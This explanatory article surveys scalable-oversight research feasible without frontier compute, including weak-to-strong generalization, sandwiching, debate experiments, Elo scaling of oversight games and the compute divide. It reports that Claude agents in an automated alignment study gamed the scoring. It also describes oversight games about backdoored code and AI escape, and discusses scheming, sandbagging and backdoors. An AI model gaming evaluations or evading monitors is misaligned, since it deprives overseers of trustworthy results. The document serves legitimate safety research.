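1. Split the training questions in half and fine-tune a small model on the first half, with correct labels. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label the second half. Its labels are probabilities, such as 70% yes, and some of them point the wrong way.
3. Fine-tune a larger model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
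4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of the best the larger model can do on the task.
5. Test all three on new questions with correct labels.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling 80, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A student that copies its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, scores 60 and has a PGR of 0. A student that does worse than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

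PGR is unreliable when the supervisor and the ceiling have similar scores. If they score 67.7 and 69.4, an error of half a point in the student's score changes PGR by 0.29.

### What OpenAI found

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven powers of ten. Their "GPT-2-level" supervisor was a small member of that family, not GPT-2 itself. GPT-4, the largest student, was OpenAI's best model at the time.

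"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested models on three kinds of task. The language tasks came from 22 public datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. In the chess puzzles, the model had to find the best next move. The reward modelling task used OpenAI's private ChatGPT data, and the model had to predict which of several chatbot answers people preferred.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student on PGR |
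|---|---|---|
| Language | over 20% even for very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rises |
| Chess | near zero for the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps | falls |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never over 20% | little change |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the results were weakest in reward modelling, the closest of the three settings to how developers train chatbots. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary training on human ratings would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

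They improved on plain training in several ways, the most successful of which was an auxiliary confidence loss. In its simplest form, which EleutherAI sets out, the student trains towards a mixture of two answers:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose α is 0.5, the supervisor assigns a 70% probability to yes, and the student favors no. The target probability for yes is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0, or 35%, so the student learns to keep its own answer. On the language tasks, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half the gap with plain training and nearly 80% with the confidence loss. With the smallest supervisor, the median share of the gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%.

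Training a series of increasingly large models, each on labels from the one before, helped with chess but did little for language tasks and nothing for reward modelling. For reward modelling, first training the student on the text of the chatbot conversations, without the ratings, raised PGR by 10 to 20 points. No method worked on all three kinds of task.

### Why a student can beat its supervisor

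The usual explanation is that the larger model learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so the weak labels only have to indicate what knowledge is relevant. For example, if the model already has a good representation of whether a review is positive, it may learn to use that representation from the labels more easily than it learns the supervisor's particular mistakes.

A student can still learn those mistakes if training goes on long enough. With unlimited weak labels, it should eventually copy the supervisor exactly, for a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the gap between student and supervisor was large, as the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism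 for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, also favours an intermediate number of weak labels over a very large one. It cites a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues in which too many labels eventually removed the effect, even between models far apart in capacity.

Larger student models copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This result is encouraging for small experiments, but it may not hold when the supervisor is human.

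### Why the results may be too optimistic

Burns and colleagues describe two ways in which their experiment differs from the real problem, and both probably make PGR too high.

The first concerns imitation. Future models will have trained on vast amounts of human writing, so they will be very good at predicting what a person would say. When people label their training data, these models could easily learn to give the answer a person would give, errors included. The students in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting a small model's answers, so the supervisor's errors were hard for them to copy and they were more likely to learn the task itself. In OpenAI's own tests with artificial supervisors, students generalized better when the errors were harder to imitate, which supports this worry.

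The second concerns the student's pretraining. One of the language datasets consists of simple science questions, and GPT-4's pretraining data almost certainly included similar questions with good answers written by people. The student was therefore already trained on examples of the performance that the experiment tries to elicit. Human text would contain no examples of superhuman performance. A model might instead acquire superhuman abilities by trial and error, and weak labels may be less effective at eliciting abilities that were absent from its pretraining data.

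Burns and colleagues partly tested the second concern with images. The student was a vision model pretrained on unlabelled pictures, and the supervisor was AlexNet, a much weaker image classifier. The student clearly beat AlexNet. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) used the same pairing and measured an accuracy of 54.9% for AlexNet, 66.8% for the student and 74.5% for the ceiling, a PGR of 0.61. So the effect does not require the student to have seen the answers in pretraining. But people are good at recognizing objects in photographs, so the test doesn't reach superhuman ability.

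The concern about imitation is harder to test with models alone. Burns and colleagues suggest having schoolchildren supervise the strongest current models, which would introduce real human errors. This depends more on recruiting volunteers than on compute, so it would suit a university.

### Open replications

Outsiders can't repeat the original experiment exactly, because OpenAI's models and reward data are private. EleutherAI repeated the language part with open-weight models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen1.5 to supervise Llama 3 8B. It used OpenAI's datasets and a few others, 25 in all. On four, every model was almost perfect, which left no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on the other 21.

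The confidence loss was less successful. It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement had a p-value of 0.135, so it could easily be due to chance. EleutherAI also retrained fresh students on the first student's labels, and tried dropping the labels that a probe of the student's activations disagreed with. Neither gave a consistent improvement.

This is consistent with OpenAI's result, because the confidence loss helped mainly across very large compute gaps between supervisor and student. If developers train larger models on proportionally more tokens, as EleutherAI assumes, EleutherAI's student took about 250 times as much compute as its supervisor, a gap of 2.4 powers of ten. OpenAI's widest gap was about seven powers of ten, and its chart shows little benefit from the loss at a gap the size of EleutherAI's.

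Later work reached a much higher PGR with an even smaller pair, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervising a 4-billion-parameter one. According to the post *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on the most promising earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Several copies of Claude then worked on the problem for five more days and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

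The figure of 0.97 calls for caution. Anthropic acknowledges that the agents gamed the scoring in ways it had not anticipated, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the results vanished in production. The agents also got a score for each idea from an evaluation server. People supervising a superhuman system could not get such scores, because nobody would have the correct labels. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct labels many times, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets out of that process.

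### How much pretraining the effect needs

If the student's knowledge comes from pretraining, weak-to-strong generalization should be missing from a student that has had too little of it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using 154 public checkpoints of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model and 317 of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. Each checkpoint served as a student, supervised by a one-billion-parameter model from the same suite. The tasks were to predict which answers people would find more helpful or more harmless. They trained only a linear classifier on top of each frozen checkpoint and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

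Students from early checkpoints did not beat the supervisor. Students from later checkpoints improved and overtook it, after which scores fluctuated without rising further. The pattern was similar in both suites.

Yao and colleagues describe this as a phase transition and give the first 15 Pythia checkpoints as an example of the early phase. The fifteenth comes at step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training. The effect may therefore begin to appear in a student after only a small part of a normal pretraining run.

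The early failures are also less surprising than they sound. The supervisor stayed the same throughout, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model that had barely begun training was probably not yet more capable than its supervisor, despite being larger.

Yao and colleagues also offer a theory, in which the correct answer depends on a single direction in a high-dimensional space. In 10,000 dimensions, a randomly initialized student typically has a correlation of about 0.01 with that direction, and training can't find the signal among the noise. Pretraining brings the student roughly into line with that direction, after which training on even imperfect labels moves it closer, until the supervisor's errors stop further progress. For three example networks, the proof covers only students that start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, but in simulations some succeeded from as far as about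 50 degrees.

Yao and colleagues call pretraining an "essential prerequisite", which is too strong as a general claim. They note that other theorists have derived the effect without pretraining, for instance through strong regularization, and they limit their own argument to language models. They also found that a linear probe of a checkpoint predicted its success as a student better than its pretraining loss did. But the student was itself a linear classifier on the same activations, so one would expect a close match.

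### Unfamiliar data and written answers

In the original design, the supervisor labels questions much like those it trained on. Human supervisors of a superhuman system would often face unfamiliar material, as a radiologist does with scans from a new type of machine. Jeon and colleagues simulated this by training AlexNet on ordinary photographs and then having it label photographs under 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the student performed worse than its supervisor.

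The experiments also included wildlife photographs from new locations, tissue slides from new hospitals and satellite images from different years. The supervisor averaged 45.6%, the student 46.8% and the ceiling 81.2%. The student was capable of far better results, but training on the supervisor's labels brought it barely above the supervisor.

The damage was smaller on text. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one on product reviews, PGR was 53% on familiar reviewers and 30% on new ones. On one test of harmless chatbot answers, PGR was about the same whether or not the supervisor had trained on that kind of judgement. However, the shifted tests also had more training examples, which may have hidden part of the damage.

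Jeon and colleagues reduced the problem by using several supervisors and letting the student learn how much weight to give each. The student usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without being told which it was. The average PGR on the three image sets rose from 2% to 16%. Their supervisors differed mainly in random seed, whereas human experts would probably disagree in more systematic ways.

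Training on written answers instead of labels can go wrong even when the data is familiar. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports tests in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model learned from answers written by a 3-billion-parameter one. Before this training, the large model averaged 35.2 on two instruction-following benchmarks, and the small one averaged 22.8. Training on the small model's answers lowered the large model's score to 23.4, almost the same as the small model's. Adding a confidence loss raised this only to 25.3. The paper's own method, which favours words that the small model became more likely to use after preference training, raised the large model's score to 52.7.

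### Whether a wider gap helps or hurts

Researchers need to know how the effect changes with the gap between supervisor and student, because the gap between people and a future system could be wider than any in these experiments. The studies seem to disagree about this, partly because a researcher can widen the gap either by making the student stronger or by making the supervisor weaker, and the two have different effects.

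| Study and task | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, language | stronger student | PGR rises |
| Burns and colleagues, chess | stronger student | PGR falls |
| Jeon and colleagues, reviews | student from 7 to 14 billion parameters | PGR rises from 30% to 50% |
| Jeon and colleagues, medical exams | student from 7 to 70 billion | PGR stays at about 18% |
| Burns and colleagues, language and chess | weaker supervisor | PGR falls |
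| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, instructions | supervisor from 7 to 1.5 billion | smaller gain in win rate |

Results were worse with a weaker supervisor in every comparison. The evidence on whether stronger students do better is mixed, and theory doesn't settle the question. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under certain conditions, a large enough student comes close to an average over possible teachers, which makes it more likely to outperform its own teacher. But this result assumes a particular loss function, and the larger chess students did worse than the smaller ones.

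The choice of measure also affects the conclusion. On the medical exams, the 7-billion-parameter student gained 0.3 of a possible 1.9 points, and the 70-billion-parameter student gained 1.9 of a possible 10.7. PGR is about the same for both, but the larger student gained about six times as many points. Reporting only points gained would suggest that the wider gap helped, while reporting only PGR would suggest that it made no difference. Either report should also mention that the smaller student's gain is too small to trust.

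Results from small pairs of models may not carry over to larger pairs. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, a 3-billion-parameter model supervising a 7-billion one produced a much larger gain than a 1.5-billion model supervising a 3-billion one. The size ratio is about two in both pairs, so the gain depended on the models' absolute size as well as their relative size.

The clearest example is the confidence loss, which slightly hurt small students and greatly helped the largest ones in OpenAI's tests. A university group comparing methods on small models would probably have discarded the method that worked best on GPT-4. The open-weight Kimi K2.5 scores well above the original GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index, so such a group could now test the loss on a student more capable than the ones OpenAI used.

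## Other ways to recreate a capability gap

When a small model supervises a larger one, it only labels data, whereas a human supervisor could also ask questions, demand evidence or notice that two answers contradict each other. Other researchers have therefore put people in the supervisor's place, hidden information from a capable supervisor, or rated many models on one scale and measured how well supervision works at different gaps in rating. Most of these experiments train no models, so they mainly require people's time and fees for using commercial models.

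### Sandwiching

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed studying models that know more about a subject than some people but less than experts. The design is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

1. Researchers choose a task on which the model has the knowledge to beat non-experts but is still worse than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get the best possible performance out of the model, with no help from experts or from anything experts have written.
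3. When the non-experts are satisfied, experts grade the result.
4. The researchers revise the method and repeat the process.

The experts provide a reliable check, and the goal is a method that works so consistently on the first attempt that nobody needs the check.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested a simplified version at Anthropic. Participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant but not train it, and answer keys replaced the experts. The two tasks were MMLU and QuALITY, which consists of questions about stories of around 5,000 words. For QuALITY, participants had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, but the assistant had the full text.

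| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| People with the model, votes pooled by confidence | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People working with the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic, and they often restarted the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer.

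The scores come from four people per task, each answering 100 questions with the model and 100 without. Bowman and colleagues hired five per task, but on each task one person working alone did far better than the others (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY) and beat the model. They excluded these two because sandwiching requires non-experts who know less than the model. The exclusion is reasonable, but it lowers the unaided average, which would have been about 63% on MMLU with the fifth person included.

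Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, feedback that supervisors of a superhuman system would not have. This seems to have taught them little, since their accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. Overconfidence is a more serious problem. On the 84 MMLU questions where the pooled vote's confidence was highest, at 99%, its accuracy was 81%.

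Later experiments have restored some of what Bowman's group left out. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), users without enough software expertise to check the results try to get a model to build what they want, and experts only evaluate the product. Others vary the help people get. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), human fact-checkers saw eight different subsets of an AI system's output, such as its evidence or its reasoning. Each experiment took about 185 hours of rating, which would cost about $3,700 at $20 an hour, the minimum that Bowman's participants earned.

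### Debates about a hidden text

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way of supervising AI. Two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, so the judge can pick the right answer even if they couldn't find it alone.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) created a capability gap by hiding the QuALITY stories from the judge. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for three rounds, each defending one of two possible answers. They could quote the story, and software marked the genuine quotes. For comparison, the researchers tested "consultancy", in which a single model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge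 questioned it.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge can read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89%, from earlier work |

Before the debate, the language model judge did no better than guessing between the two answers. Debate closed about 60% of the gap between its accuracy and that of a judge who had read the story, and almost all of the gap for human judges. Khan and colleagues also made the arguments more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions and keeping the one a judge was most likely to prefer. This raised the judge's accuracy in debates but lowered it in consultancies, where nobody argued against a persuasive wrong answer.

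This setup relies heavily on the quote checker. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. A superhuman system's claims may not rest on a short passage that a person could check. The judge could also have answered the question if it had the text, whereas a supervisor who lacks ability could not answer it even after reading everything.

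### Judges who lack ability

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared the two kinds of gap in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They used Gemini Pro 1.5 for the debaters and four models of varying strength as judges, on nine tasks of 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge and debaters had the same information.

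When the article was hidden from the judge, debate made every judge more accurate except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Even weak judges were still less accurate with debate than when they could read the article. Results were mixed on the text tasks where nothing was hidden.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
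| Gemini Pro 1.5, same model as the debaters | worse |

With four judges tested, a single p-value of 0.037 is weak evidence. Kenton and colleagues consider the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the arguments and Gemini Pro 1.5 had no capability gap to close. They also suspect that training prepared the judges to answer questions but not to weigh debates, so a judge trained to do so might do better.

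Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a trade-off between hiding information from the judge and using a weaker model as the judge. Hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning intact, but a superhuman system would probably also reason and persuade better than its supervisor. A weaker judge captures more of that difference, but it may reason so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise.

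*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested both people and weaker models as judges, without hiding any information from them. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over 100 claims about subjects such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate.

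| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People without expertise | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The improvement for people is statistically significant, as are the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma, but the human data don't fully support the title. The people who judged debates happened to start below chance, so some improvement was likely anyway. Another group, who questioned a single adviser, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, so the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be random variation.

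The size of the gap is also unclear. Carro and colleagues chose a debater that ranks above the judges on general benchmarks and measured how much each judge knew beforehand, but they don't report how often the debater would have answered correctly. This matters because, as they note, a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate helps only when the debaters can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can.

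In another version, Carro's group lowered the models' starting accuracy to about 50% by instructing half of the judges to hold a false general belief about the subject. This is an easy way to create a gap, but a model told to believe something false may still know the truth and only act as if it believes the falsehood. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief fell from 13% to 8% after the debate.

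### Rating the gap on an Elo scale

A design with one supervisor and one stronger system shows what happens at a single gap. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how success changes as the gap grows. They used Elo ratings, which come from chess and turn a difference in rating into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

Here d is how many points the player is behind. Equal players each expect 50%. A player 200 points behind expects 24%, and one 400 points behind expects 1/11, or about 9%.

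1. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.
2. They had the models play four games against one another, with one side as overseer and the other trying to defeat oversight.
3. From the win rates, they gave each model two further ratings per game, one for each role.
4. They fitted lines that predict these game ratings from the general rating.
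5. They used the lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system 400 general points stronger.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | find the secret killer in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Debate | pick the true side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

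Success fell further for stronger systems. The debate figure is much higher than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time. The Wargames figure is close to the 9% in the chess formula only by coincidence, because a 400-point gap in general rating can be a much larger or smaller gap in a particular game.

An overseer can first supervise a slightly stronger model, which then supervises a stronger one still, and the best number of steps can be estimated. Suppose overseers have a 300-point advantage in some game when general ratings are equal. With one step across a 400-point gap, the overseer is 100 points behind and has a 36% chance of winning. With two steps of 200 points, the overseer is 100 points ahead at each step, which gives a 64% chance per step and 41% overall. With three steps, the overall chance falls to 38% because every step has to succeed.

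Engels and colleagues estimated the outcomes of these chains without running them. They measured single steps and multiplied the probabilities, which assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. They also acknowledge that Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of ability, since the ratings may partly reflect what voters like.

### What a small-scale gap has to preserve

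Researchers who use these designs assume that some property of their gap matches the gap between people and a future system. That property could be the difference in ability. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), a theoretical paper, represents each system's capability by a single number that determines its accuracy. If that number were enough to predict how debate affects a judge, two judges who are equally accurate on their own should respond similarly to the same debaters. In Carro's experiment, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at about 85% accuracy, and debate made one better and the other apparently worse, although the decline could be chance (p = 0.068).

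Even on the Elo scale, the same gap in general rating can lead to different success rates. Suppose an overseer's game rating equals its general rating g, and an evader's game rating is 500 + 0.5g. An overseer with a general rating of 1,000 facing an evader at 1,400 is 200 points behind in the game and succeeds 24% of the time. If both general ratings rise by 400 points, the gap between them is unchanged, but the two are level in the game and the overseer succeeds half the time. Engels and colleagues found different slopes for the two roles in all four games, so a 400-point gap between weak models is a poor substitute for the same gap between strong ones.

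The ratio of abilities is a less promising candidate. Elo ratings have no true zero, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change the ratios without changing any predictions. Parameters and compute do have a true zero, but in the weak-to-strong experiments, two pairs of models with about the same size ratio produced very different gains.

There is better evidence that the kind of gap matters. In Kenton's experiments, the same debaters clearly helped the same judges when an article was hidden from the judges, but helped little or not at all when nothing was hidden. The tasks also differed, so the questions may explain part of the contrast. A researcher can separate the two effects by asking the same questions with and without a hidden article, as Kenton and colleagues did with one set of graduate-level science questions. Bowman's results fit the same pattern. The assistant raised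 people's scores by 28 points when they lacked time to read and by 18 when they lacked knowledge.

A gap between two language models may also differ in kind from a gap between a person and a model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a weaker model supervised a stronger one's training on mathematics problems. The researchers warn that the two models had similar architectures and training data, and that people supervising a superhuman system may face different failures.

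The supervisor's absolute ability also seems to matter, at least up to a point. The weakest judge gained nothing from debate in Kenton's study, and Gemma 3 did much worse after debate in Carro's. A supervisor apparently has to be able to follow an argument to benefit from this kind of help. Above that level, the effect of ability is less clear. People and language models both gained 28 points from Khan's debates, but when a single adviser argued unopposed, people gained 18 and language models only 6.

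The safest design for a small laboratory therefore varies the supervisor's capability and the gap separately, and measures how well each side does the task alone. It should include a supervisor as strong as the system it supervises, because any benefit in that case can't come from bridging a gap. The outcome measured should also match the intended use. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, the judge grades a stronger model's proposed answer, which is closer to how developers train models than choosing between two options.

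None of these measures covers whether the stronger system is trying to mislead its supervisor. Sandwiching with a helpful assistant involves almost no deception. Debate involves some, because one side has to defend a wrong answer, but Khan and colleagues note that their debaters had been trained to be honest and might argue for falsehoods less well than a deceptive model would. Engels's group used prompts to tell its models to evade oversight. It would have preferred to fine-tune them, but many of the models were closed. A university group could do that fine-tuning itself with open-weight models, though they would span a narrower range of abilities.

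## How much research without frontier compute can establish

Researchers disagree about how far experiments like these can replace work on the most capable models. Some think safety research has to happen at the frontier, others think smaller or older models are enough for much of it, and many academics are somewhere in between. The disagreement also affects what companies do, because the first view gives people who worry about AI a reason to build frontier models themselves.

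### The case for frontier access

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company exists largely because its founders believed that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic grants that researchers could in principle learn enough from smaller models, but it thinks large models are qualitatively different and can change suddenly as they grow, and it gives four other reasons for studying them.

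1. Many of the most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human level.
2. Some safety methods work only on large models. Anthropic's examples are debate and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles.
3. The worry is about future models, so researchers need to know how methods and properties change with scale.
4. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

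Not all of these reasons require the newest model. The third supports measuring at many sizes, since a company that studied only its latest model could not see a trend. The second has some support, because Gemma 7B was the only judge in Kenton's experiments that debate never helped. But that shows only that a method needs models with some minimum ability, and open-weight models have since overtaken the closed models of 2023. The first and fourth are harder to answer. If a danger depends on an ability that only the newest models have, no experiment on an older model will reveal it.

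Anthropic also admits that safety research on large models might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. It sells such models, so it has an interest in concluding that building them is necessary. *The Checklist*, an essay on how an AI developer could succeed at safety, ranks staying close to the frontier, subject to safety constraints, as perhaps the top priority for now.

Another argument is that safety methods may not carry over to new models. If each new generation of models has a 25% chance of breaking a given method, the method has a 42% chance (0.75³) of still working after three generations. Somebody therefore has to retest it on every generation, which requires access to the new models.

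The 25% failure rate is only an illustration, and the real rate can't be estimated from the case histories of Muon and other methods. Even if it were right, it would be an argument for testing on large models, which takes much less compute than doing all the research on them. Suppose developing a method takes 50 experiments, each using 1 unit of compute on a small model or 100 on a large one. Doing everything on the large model takes 5,000 units. Developing the method on the small model and testing it once on the large one takes 150. If a quarter of methods fail the test, a researcher needs 1.33 attempts on average for each success, or 200 units. Developing on the small model takes less compute as long as more than 3% of methods carry over to the large one.

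This calculation assumes that the large test reveals a failure when there is one. That is doubtful for a method meant to catch deception, because a large model that fools the method may fool the testers too.

### The case for smaller and older models

Some safety researchers accept that future dangerous systems will be very different from current models, but expect models about as capable as today's to stay important. One reason is that a developer who suspects a powerful model of scheming (secretly working against its overseers) could have a weaker model monitor it. The developer would need to be confident that the weaker model wasn't scheming, and the best model that meets this condition may be no more capable than those available now.

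The other reason is that if AI systems take over much of the work of running experiments, labour will become plentiful and compute relatively scarcer. Researchers would then put a lot of effort into shrinking experiments, and many of the smaller versions might run on models like today's. Both reasons are forecasts, and the first could easily be wrong if developers get better at verifying strong models' goals.

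Size sweeps could also help detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. Researchers could fit a trend to trusted models, meaning those too weak to sandbag, and check whether a stronger model scores below it. A shortfall would only justify a closer look, since scores can also flatten or reverse for other reasons.

In the middle view, academics show that an idea works on a model of perhaps 7 billion parameters, and someone with more compute tests it on a larger one. Muon followed this path from a public speed contest to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. This works less well for ideas that no company likes. Academics also drop some ideas before trying them because they expect to need more compute than they have, and those ideas never appear in the literature.

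### Who trains large models and who publishes

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) measured academics' share of large-scale models. They examined 650 notable machine-learning models and classed a model as large-scale if its compute was in the top quarter for its time. Academic laboratories produced about 65% of the large-scale models in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Industry-only teams produced about 81% in 2022.

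The gap was widest for models that learn from unlabelled data, as language models do. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and academic institutions alone made one. The largest such model from an academically led team was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. Its developers had access to supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but the model still used less than 1% as much compute as the largest industry model.

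The result depends on what counts as notable. Companies can easily get a model into wide use, so Besiroglu and colleagues left out models that qualified only because they were widely used. The data also stop in 2022.

Academics have turned to studying models that companies release. Papers on Google's BERT and its relatives at NeurIPS, a leading conference, more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, or about 3% of all papers there. Across the 25 largest subfields, a 10% rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams. This correlation can't show that a lack of compute drove academics out, because some may have left when companies had already crowded the topic.

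The divide also affects how much code becomes public. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that presented new models and fitted a formula for the chance that a team released its code. The odds for an all-industry team were 22% of those for an all-academic team. About 81% of academic teams released their code (odds of 4.4 to 1), so the formula implies odds of 0.96 to 1 for industry teams, or a release rate of about 49%. The sample is small (p = 0.035), so the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

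Companies can hold back papers as well as code. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for unflattering implications, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". This is an anonymous account of one company, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is. But if companies withhold bad news more often than good news, the published record on frontier models will look too reassuring. Outsiders who work on weaker models have the advantage that they can publish what they find.

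### Analog models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that governments should require any company that releases a frontier model to also release an "analog model", a small, related model for outsiders.

1. The analog has a similar architecture to the large model and trains on the same data with the same objectives. The developer then distils the large model into it, which means training it to imitate the large model's outputs.
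2. It has between 0.5% and 5% as many parameters.
3. The developer publishes it one to three months after the large model, under a permissive licence, with training scripts and a general description of the data.

For a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the analog would have between 14 and 140 billion. The wide range is meant to protect trade secrets. A competitor who saw an 8-billion-parameter analog could work out only that the full model had between 160 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters.

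The proposal depends on the claim that safety methods found in small models "reliably transfer" to much larger ones. Its main evidence is two experiments with steering vectors. Researchers can translate such a vector to fit a model of another width, as Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) did in three steps in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*.

1. For each of 100,000 tokens, they took the vector that the small model uses to score that token as the next one, and the corresponding vector in the large model.
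2. They fitted a matrix A that turns the small model's vectors into the large model's as closely as possible.
3. They multiplied the small model's steering vector by A and added the result to the large model's activations.

Suppose the small model has width 2, the large one has width 3, and A has the rows (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). The politeness vector (2, −1) then becomes (2, −2, 1).

Lee and colleagues moved vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to the 8-billion-parameter one. Most of the translated vectors had effects similar to those of vectors found in the larger model itself. They measured this by how likely the model was to pick one of two printed answers, which is a narrower test than observing its behaviour in conversation. In the other experiment, a group led by Narmeen Oozeer, who also co-wrote the proposal,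 moved a vector that disabled a backdoor from a 0.5-billion-parameter model to models with 1.5 and 3 billion.

Neither experiment used models larger than 8 billion parameters, yet Upadhyay and colleagues expect the same results in models with 70 or even 700 billion. In Lee's results, token vectors were arranged similarly across sizes of GPT-2 and Llama 3, but much less so in Gemma 2, which was also the exception in Bowen's poisoning sweep. The proposal cites weak-to-strong generalization as further support, but that research tested whether a large model can learn from a small one's labels, not whether findings about a small model's internals also hold in a large one.

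Later experiments have covered wider gaps. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) also fits a linear map between models of one family that share a tokenizer. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) report moving a vector that affects harmful tool use from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to the 70-billion-parameter one.

The widest gap is in Vitenko's (2026) work in *VERS* on Alibaba's Qwen3 reasoning models, which often recheck correct answers. Vitenko used a tool that describes a model's activations in words and converts edited descriptions back into activations. At 35 points where a 1.7-billion-parameter model was about to express doubt, he edited the description to predict that the model would carry on, then averaged the resulting changes in activations into one steering vector. On school mathematics problems, the vector cut the small model's output by 46%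 and its accuracy by 0.8 points.

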